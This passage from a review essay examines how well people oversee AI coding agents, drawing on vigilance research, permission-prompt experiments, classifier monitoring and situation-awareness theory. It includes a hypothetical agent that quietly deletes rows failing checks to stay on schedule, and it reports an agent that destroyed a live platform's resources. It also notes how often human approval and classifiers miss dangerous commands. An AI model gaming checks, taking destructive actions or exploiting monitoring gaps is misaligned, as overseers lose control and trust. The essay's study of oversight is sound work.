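When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that people who missed failures while doing other tasks were still able to monitor, but had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. A developer who writes code while an agent works is in the more difficult position of monitoring while doing another task. This habit of shifting attention also contributes to failures when a person has to take over suddenly, which a later section covers.

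Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* asks whether a better AI makes people try less. His model assumes that checking takes effort and always gives the right answer, so a person checks only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. As the AI improves, people check fewer cases, and the person and AI together can perform worse. The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it is a poor fit for an agent that might delete a database.

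He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The estimates below adjust for differences between recruiters.

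| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. This is the firmest result, but recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so "falling asleep" is a strong phrase for it. The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably (p = 0.52), and the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a ten-point score that also counted confidence.

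Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI, so relying on their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favourably ("very well" rather than "well"), which may have caused part of the effect. The experiment supports the claim that people put in less effort when they expect an AI to be right, but it gives little support to deliberately using a worse one.

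### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch a dangerous request from a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

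Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers who saw it early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also reported that ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The 3% is hard to interpret alone, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. The higher rate for plans suggests that users give them more thought, although users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach.

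The company published this to justify replacing most permission prompts in its product with an automated check. Its testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. For these testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, but it could be quite different for developers working on a live database.

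The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not state how many testers saw the command late, or whether its timing was random. A tester on the fifty-first prompt has both worked longer and seen 50 harmless requests in a row, so the design cannot separate a vigilance decrement from a prevalence effect.

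### What changed after 50 prompts

Signal detection theory could narrow this down, but it requires the testers' false-alarm rate, which Anthropic has not published. Suppose the testers began by rejecting 3% of safe commands, the rate at which real users reject prompts. With a hit rate of 17%, d′ would be about 0.93. Three things could then have happened by the time the hit rate fell to 5%.

| Situation | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | d′ | c |
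|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Later, false alarms fall sharply | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later, about 70% of prompts approved unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If false rejections stayed at 3%, the testers had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If false rejections fell to 0.5%, the testers could still distinguish the two as well as before, and only their criterion for rejecting a command had changed. In the last row, testers read three prompts in ten as carefully as at the start and approved the rest without reading them. This lowers d′ somewhat, even though they judge the commands they do read as well as before.

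The published data fit all three, but the vendor may well be able to settle the matter, because more than a thousand testers should have answered enough safe prompts to distinguish 3% from 0.5%.

### What could help

The remedy depends on the cause. Developers whose sensitivity has fallen need rest, or prompts that make danger easier to see. If only their criterion has moved, rest may do little, and designers should try to change what developers expect. Developers who have stopped reading the prompts need something that breaks the routine.

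Even without the decline, testers would miss most dangerous commands, because they caught only 17% of them at the start. With d′ at 0.93, a developer who wanted to catch half of the dangerous commands would have to reject about 18% of the safe ones. To catch half while rejecting only 3% of safe commands, the developer's d′ would have to double to about 1.9. The most obvious way to raise d′ is to state each command's consequences in the prompt.

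If people catch more dangerous actions when they see fewer prompts, the expected-value rule for asking favours prompts about only the riskiest actions. The prevalence experiments support this assumption, since dangerous actions would then make up a larger share of the prompts. But the benefit may be lost when users choose which prompts to remove. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which removes prompts about dangerous actions along with those about safe ones.

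**Seeded test errors.** Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probes also improve detection. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

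Further experiments showed that the probes worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people find targets resembling the probes. This seriously limits their use with AI agents, whose errors vary much more than letters do. A company that used only file deletions as probes might train its staff to overlook a leaked password. The probes were also frequent, with one for every five real trials.

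Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. These bursts also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Even if seeded errors don't improve attention, they are still useful for measuring how often people catch a bad request.

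Forcing a delay before the "approve" button becomes active may not be enough to stop people from missing rare errors. Becker and colleagues list delayed responses among the measures that failed to eliminate the prevalence effect, along with showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

Mackworth's results support breaks, and Sharpe and colleagues want employers to revise shifts and rotation schedules to fit the limits of attention, though they note that there is no agreed standard for how long people should monitor continuously. Rotation suits lifeguards better than developers, because a colleague who takes over an AI agent halfway through a migration does not know what the agent has done. Rest may also not change how often people expect errors. In several studies described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had trained with frequent signals later did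 better than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the later test. It might therefore help to show new users many dangerous commands in training before they approve any real ones.

**Approval of plans.** A plan gives users a few decisions to make and the context to make them, and the 39% rejection rate shows that users are willing to say no. Nobody has yet published a test that plants dangerous steps in plans, so it is unclear how many of them users would catch. A plan also can't cover what the agent decides later. Alexey Grigorev's agent proposed its destroy command in the middle of the job, after the state file had changed. Plan approval would protect against such a case only if the agent had to ask permission again whenever it departed from the plan.

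In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it let through. A person who checked everything after the classifier, as attentively as these testers did, would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

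It makes more sense to have people review only the commands that the classifier flags. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that the classifier flags 89% of these and 1% of the safe ones (the 1% is an illustrative figure). The reviewer then reads about 109 commands instead of 10,000, and has much more reason to expect a dangerous one, because about 9 of the 109 (8%) are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all commands.

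Any dangerous command that the classifier misses runs without anyone seeing it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated checks are better than having people constantly click to approve commands, but points to the 11% that the classifier missed. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Sharpe and colleagues add that people who only handle an AI's exceptions have the role least suited to human attention, and are likely to disengage further as the AI becomes more reliable.

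Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less conclusively than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Users can follow that advice more easily if they have few other actions to review.

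## Situation awareness: its three levels, its measurement and the dispute over the concept

Someone who reviews only an agent's riskiest actions can read a request carefully and still approve a disastrous action, because the danger often lies in facts the request leaves out. The reviewer needs to know which database is live, what the agent has already changed and what it will do next. This knowledge is called situation awareness (SA). *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,860 empirical studies, with more on driving (600) and healthcare (572) than on aviation (428).

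### Three levels

In 1995 Endsley expanded her definition into a model with three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose the developer's agent replaces the current state file with an old one, as Grigorev's did. The developer then needs to know things about the migration and also about the agent:

| Level | Awareness of the task | Awareness of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A different state file is now in use | The agent has switched from copying to deleting |
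| Comprehension | The file describes the live platform | The agent takes everything in the file to be a duplicate |
| Projection | Deleting what the file lists will take the platform offline | The agent will delete it all with one command, without checking for a backup |

A person can know what is in one column without knowing what is in the other. For example, a developer may know that the file describes the live platform and still approve the command because they expect the agent to leave live systems alone. The SAT transparency model, which a later section covers, uses the same three levels to specify what an agent should reveal about itself.

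In Endsley's model, people's goals direct their attention towards some facts and determine what those facts mean to them. A developer who wants to finish tonight watches the progress count, while one who wants to lose no data looks for the latest backup. Events can also change the goal, as when an error message makes a developer stop trying to finish a migration and find out what broke. Endsley thought people have to keep switching between pursuing a goal and watching for events that should change it, because someone who only pursues the goal will miss those events.

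Working memory limits how much of this a person can piece together at once, especially when the task is new to them. Experienced people get round the limit by recognising a familiar pattern and recalling from long-term memory what it means and what usually follows. This is fast, but it can mislead them when a situation only looks familiar. An engineer who has run a destroy command a hundred times on test systems may assume that a live system is another test system.

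Endsley also distinguished SA from the decision that follows it. A developer can understand the situation fully and still make a bad decision, or misunderstand it and make a good one by luck.

### From decisions to a display

To find out which facts people need, designers use goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals, breaks each goal into smaller ones, and asks what decisions each involves. For every decision, the analyst then lists what the person has to perceive, comprehend and project. Part of the developer's analysis might look like this:

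- Goal: move the database without losing data
- Smaller goal: remove leftovers safely
- Decision: should this deletion go ahead?
- Perceive: what the command would delete, whether customers are using it, and the date and location of the last backup
- Comprehend: whether the backup would survive the deletion, and whether the agreed plan included this step
- Project: how long it would take to restore the data, and what the agent will do if the developer refuses

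A prompt that shows only the command covers at most the first item on this list. A prompt based on the full list would add the backup's location and omit the agent's running commentary, which is irrelevant to the decision.

According to the National Academies, analysts have used such methods extensively for military pilots and command staff. Those jobs have fairly stable goals. A general-purpose agent may migrate a database and then book travel, so nobody can analyse every task in advance. A company could instead analyse the types of decision that recur across tasks, such as deleting data, spending money or sending a message to a customer.

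### Three ways to measure it

Endsley's measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a person carries out a task in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the screens. The person then answers questions at all three levels, such as which database is serving customers or whether the agent's next step goes beyond the plan. The task resumes, and the experimenter scores the answers against what was true when the simulation froze.

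Because the screens are blank during the questions, SAGAT measures only what people remember. A developer who has forgotten the date of the backup but could look it up in two seconds gets no credit. SAGAT is also hard to use outside a simulator, because few workplaces can pause work while people answer questions.

Questions about what an AI agent will do next are difficult to score, because the same agent may act differently from the same starting point. But experimenters could copy the agent when they freeze the task, then run it forward from that point many times. If the agent stops in seven runs out of ten, "it will probably stop" is the right answer.

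The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves the task running and the displays visible. The operator sees that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers. The experimenter measures the time from acceptance to answer, since a quick correct answer suggests that the operator knew the fact or knew exactly where to find it. The method suits developers, who keep much of the information they need in files. But operators can put a question off until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the moments when they know least. The question can also change the awareness it is meant to measure. For example, asking a developer which database is live may prompt them to check.

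In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor introduced in 1990, people rate themselves after the task. The usual version has ten scales from 1 to 7, grouped into understanding (U), demands on attention (D) and the supply of attention (S):

SA = U − (D − S)

If a developer's ratings add up to 18 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply, the SART score is 29, on a range from −14 to 46. SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt the task, but people cannot take into account facts they do not know they are missing. A developer who never noticed the swapped state file might give exactly these ratings. People also tend to rate their awareness more highly after a success, even a lucky one.

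All of these measures are harder to apply when several people in different places share the work. Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement* reviewed the available techniques for use in military command and control at a time when no valid and reliable technique had been designed for that setting.

### Do the measures agree, and do they predict performance?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. SAGAT detected an expected difference, for example between two displays, in about 86% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64%. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 studies found this for SAGAT. Although Endsley invented SAGAT, and a count of studies does not show how large the detected differences were, the gap between the two measures is wide.

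Most studies that used both the SART self-rating scale and a question-based measure found no reliable correlation between the scores. Self-rated awareness did rise with people's confidence, so a company that asks users whether they feel they are keeping track of what an agent is doing will mainly learn how confident they are.

Whether SA predicts performance is more contested. Endsley reported average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. She averaged only the statistically significant or nearly significant results in each paper, arguing that not every part of SA is relevant to every measure of performance. This is a fair point, but researchers have to decide which parts are relevant to which measures before they see the results.

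After Endsley's analysis appeared online, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reexamined 38 of the 46 papers she had used and included all 241 correlations. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Endsley had also given a paper the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the typical number, a single test is significant 41% of the time. A typical paper reported three correlations. If these are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%, so most papers would get the top score even though most individual tests would not be significant. The National Academies cite Endsley's analysis to support their statement that 47 studies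 showed that SA predicts performance.

A larger analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between SA scores and performance, which means that SA scores account for about 7% of the variance in performance. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

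Endsley's model allows for some of this weakness in the correlations, because performance also depends on decisions, skill and luck. Imprecise measures would also lower the correlations. Either way, if a new display raises SAGAT scores, designers still have to plant errors and count how many of them people catch, because better awareness may not lead people to catch more.

### Does SA explain anything?

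Some critics object to the concept itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that their field relies on folk models, which are everyday explanations presented as science. They said that a folk model replaces one label with another without breaking it into measurable parts, that no result can disprove it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. Their main example was automation complacency, but they also applied the criticism to SA. They wanted researchers to study what people do and rely less on guesses about people's states of mind.

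Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a circular argument that John Flach, another critic of the concept, had pointed out. An accident investigator says that a pilot lost SA because of complacency and, when asked how they know the pilot was complacent, points to the loss of SA. In Dekker's view, "loss of situation awareness" means only that investigators now know more than the pilot did then. Yet according to Dekker, 85% of the Australian transport safety bureau's reports in 1996 referred to it.

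He also objects that the phrase is used to blame people. In one case, the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Someone overseeing AI agents could face the same accusation. If an agent wrongly deleted a live database, the company could blame the developer's loss of SA and never ask why the prompt didn't name the database.

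Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure SA separately from performance by comparing what people believe with the true state of the world. They also distinguished SA from related ideas such as mental workload, which helps designers decide whether to reduce an overloaded developer's tasks or improve the display for a misinformed one.

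Their reply works for experiments but not for accident reports, where the accident may be the only evidence that someone's awareness was poor. In a SAGAT study, the experimenter has the answers before anyone knows how the task will end, so people with low scores may turn out to perform well, which would contradict the theory. The studies stop being a fair test if researchers keep only the correlations that came out as expected, which is why the dispute over Endsley's averages matters so much. When every result is included, the evidence still supports the theory, but the link between SA and performance is fairly weak.

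The concept is therefore most useful as a source of specific questions with checkable answers. A designer who learns that a user did not know which state file was in use knows what to fix, and adding that the user "lost situation awareness" gives the designer no further information.

### In a person's head or in the whole system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues argue instead that SA belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, a view called distributed situation awareness. Each part of the system holds different information, and the right information has to reach the right part in time. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, their reply to Dekker, they agree with his criticism of any theory that treats a person as a broken part, and argue that systems, rather than people, lose SA.

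In Grigorev's case, the old state file listed the course platform's resources, the agent had just started using that file, and Grigorev knew how much the platform mattered. These facts were enough to prevent the deletion, but nothing brought them together before the command ran. On the distributed view, an investigator would focus more on why the agent could replace a state file without telling anyone than on what Grigorev should have noticed.

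Endsley answered in 2015 that a file or a screen holds data, which becomes awareness only when someone perceives and understands it. Otherwise, a warning that nobody reads would count towards the system's awareness. She also pointed out that her account of teams already allows members to know different things.

Her objection is convincing for a state file but less so for an AI agent, which interprets data and predicts the results of its actions. Fang and colleagues report that researchers who study autonomous systems already attribute SA to robots and software agents. The distributed account is probably more useful for deciding what to repair, because it helps investigators find where information was not passed on. But a company that makes one person responsible for approving an agent's actions also needs to know what that person understood, which a map of the system cannot show.

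### Sharing awareness with an agent

Endsley defined team SA as the degree to which every team member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Shared SA is narrower and covers how far members understand the same things where their responsibilities overlap. The developer and the agent both have to know which database is live, but the developer does not need to know the format of every column, and the agent does not need to know why the company chose its new provider.

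The National Academies propose that people and AI systems each maintain an up-to-date picture of the task, their teammate and themselves. An agent's picture of itself should cover its limits, so that it can warn the developer when it lacks the information to tell live data from a test copy. The human's and the AI system's pictures are likely to differ, because the two get information from different sources and interpret it differently.

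Experimenters could measure shared SA by asking the developer and the agent the same SAGAT questions. They would have to compare the answers with the facts as well as with each other. If both wrongly believe the old state file is current, their answers will match, and neither will correct the other.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that even accurate agreement may not be enough. Research on team SA assumes that partners who keep exchanging information will come to understand each other better. But an agent can revise its plan halfway through a task and give fluent explanations that are hard to verify. Its priorities may also change after a model update or a change to its memory. Lou and colleagues call it "oversight decoupling" when a person and an agent agree on the state of the task but the person no longer has effective control over how the agent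 makes decisions. This differs from the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who monitors automation becomes less able to notice a failure and take over.

Suppose the developer and the agent agree that 50 of 60 tables are in place and have passed every check. But to stay on schedule, the agent has started deleting any row that would fail a check, so the company is losing data even though the two share an accurate picture of progress.

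Lou and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what they call projection congruence, or how far a person and an agent expect the same futures and give the same weight to competing goals. They recommend comparing whole ranges of possible outcomes. One simple way to do this, offered here as an illustration, is to take the smaller of the two forecast probabilities for each outcome and add these up. Suppose the developer expects that after a failed step the agent will stop (80%) or try again (20%). The agent predicts that it will stop (30%), try again (40%) or try something else (30%). The overlap is 30% + 20% + 0%, or 50%. An agent may not do what it predicts, so experimenters would also need to compare both forecasts with what the agent does in repeated runs.

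The argument is a commentary without new data, and part of it depends on definitions. A developer who does not know that the agent is deleting rows lacks awareness of the AI, so Endsley could reply that the example shows missing SA, not that SA is insufficient. Lou and colleagues' point about time is stronger. A developer may understand an agent's priorities correctly in the morning and be wrong by the afternoon, with no visible change in the task. They suggest that an agent should need new authorisation before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or hands part of the work to another system. These checkpoints do not depend on the developer noticing a change in the agent's priorities, but the developer still has to judge each request.

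## How people lose situation awareness and skill when an AI does the work

How well a developer can judge an agent's request depends partly on what the developer was doing before it arrived. A developer who has watched an agent copy thirty tables may not know which database is live, which they would have had to know to copy the tables by hand. After a year of watching, they may also no longer remember how to do the job alone. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described these losses of awareness and skill in industrial plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

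### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who distrust human operators automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation prepares people badly for both tasks.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

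Knowledge fades too, and people mostly acquire it by acting on a process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once worked manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. A company could face the same problem if its senior developers learned to run databases before agents did it for them.

Even a skilled person needs time to understand the current situation. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

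Monitoring has problems beyond the vigilance decrement. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. That person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Similarly, a coding agent could keep working around a failing connection, and the developer would see steady progress until the whole job stopped.

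Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She drew on experience in industrial plants and other people's studies, so later researchers had to measure how large these effects are.

### From watching to slow recovery

Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. People who do a task themselves choose what to look at, work out what it means, and see how the system responds to each action. People who monitor automation can receive the same information without having to use it, so they do less to connect the facts. When the automation fails, they have to work out what is going on before they can decide what to do, which delays their recovery. Similarly, people understand less of a text when their minds wander as they read, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of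 the Loop Performance Problem*.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this explanation in 1995. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The study compared five levels of automation, in which people decided alone, received recommendations, approved each of the system's choices, could veto its choices, or left every decision to it. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

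Endsley and Kiris found that people who had left the decisions to an automated system took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually. The delay was smaller for people who had worked with intermediate levels of automation. Full automation also lowered situation awareness, but only at the level of comprehension, as people perceived the basic facts about as well as the others did but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

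A company that checks its overseers by quizzing them on facts alone would therefore miss the problem.

### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or took on later stages such as choosing and carrying out actions. For each experiment, they calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result, on a scale from −1 to 1.

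| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The pattern was strongest in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and recovery from failure reached −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better. If so, an agent that lists probable duplicates would leave the developer better prepared for a failure than one that proposes a command to delete them.

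The −0.90 is tentative, though, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and researchers who worked on the meta-analysis had run both. The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the pattern holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect. In their own experiment, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full nuclear simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews handled failures no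 worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the automated procedure system kept working and should have helped operators deal with the fault. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in recovery. The operators reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased.

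These objections weaken the nuclear result as a refutation, but evidence from experts is still missing. The newer support also comes from students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might collide. For the others, it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. The automation missed six of 30 conflicts, and the students who were given only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other group.

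The safest reading for AI agents is that the effect occurs when people do simple tasks after short training, but is uncertain for experts doing familiar work. A developer supervising an agent on an unfamiliar cloud service is more like the students than a licensed nuclear crew.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. One operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator, and published its findings in 2019.

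| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving normally | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, later as another object or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before acting | Looked up at about this point |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Looking at the road |
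| 0.02 seconds | Disengaged | Took hold of the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, against company rules, and had repeatedly looked away from the road during the trip. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

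The design made such distraction more likely and more dangerous. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which left one person alone on a long, repetitive route, monitoring a system that rarely needed help. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage. The board found that Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash.

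Other design choices made the operator the only safeguard. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. They expected the operator to step in during the delay, but the car gave no warning until it was over. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

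The operator's choice to watch a programme and the company's decision to depend entirely on her attention were separate failures. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg might have survived, but the company's system would still have given its only overseer a fifth of a second's notice. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over.

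The investigators could also avoid the circular reasoning that Dekker criticised in accident reports, because the video showed where the operator was looking. Still, a single crash cannot show how often partial automation distracts people. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some experiments, drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

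### Endsley's model of oversight

Endsley brought these findings together in 2017 in the Human-Autonomy System Oversight (HASO) model. It treats situation awareness as the main influence on whether a person notices a problem and intervenes well, and it traces poor awareness to three features of a system:

- A reliable system earns trust, so people give it less of their attention.
- The way the system divides the work determines how mentally engaged people are and how much they have to do.
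- The interface determines how easily people can see and understand what the system is doing.

The operator in Tempe had little reason to look up because the car rarely failed, and she had almost nothing to do because it drove itself. The alert came late and gave her no useful information.

Endsley also drew a general conclusion, the automation conundrum. The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Total harm can still fall, because a more reliable system makes fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of tasks and its overseer catches half of these errors, so that 5 per 1,000 tasks get through. If a better agent errs in 0.1% of tasks and its overseer catches only one error in twenty, slightly fewer than 1 per 1,000 tasks gets through. But if the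 better agent errs in 0.6% of tasks and its overseer catches one error in ten, 5.4 get through, slightly more than with the original agent.

Designers can use HASO to decide which factors to measure, but not to predict how much situation awareness people will lose with a given design. Saghafian and colleagues add that an overseer needs the power to intervene as well as knowledge of the system. For example, a developer may know exactly what an agent has deleted but be unable to restore it without a backup.

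In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that machine learning makes the older problems of automation worse because its workings are hard to inspect, it may change after an update, and even its developers often don't know its limits. More capable AI also does more of the work, which puts people further out of the loop, and they are bad at noticing when this has happened. In a survey she cites, 46% of Tesla drivers believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

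Her claim that AI was "still not that intelligent" was based on the chatbots of early 2023, and newer models have made much of it outdated. The rest of her argument does not depend on that claim, because most of the difficulties she describes get worse as AI becomes more capable. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, similarly argue that because AI agents are opaque, adapt and hand tasks to other agents, operators have a poorer understanding and less time to step in. They base this on a review of testing practice and did not measure the problem in operators.

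### Losing the skill itself

A developer can recover situation awareness in minutes by reading the files, but a lost skill may take weeks or months of practice to regain. Some skills also fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display and working out what had failed. This suggests that a developer may keep the ability to type the right command longer than the ability to diagnose a fault.

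The best-known evidence on whether using AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

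The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so the patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed, or the rate may have varied with the season or already been falling. The study is an early warning, but it cannot establish that AI caused the decline.

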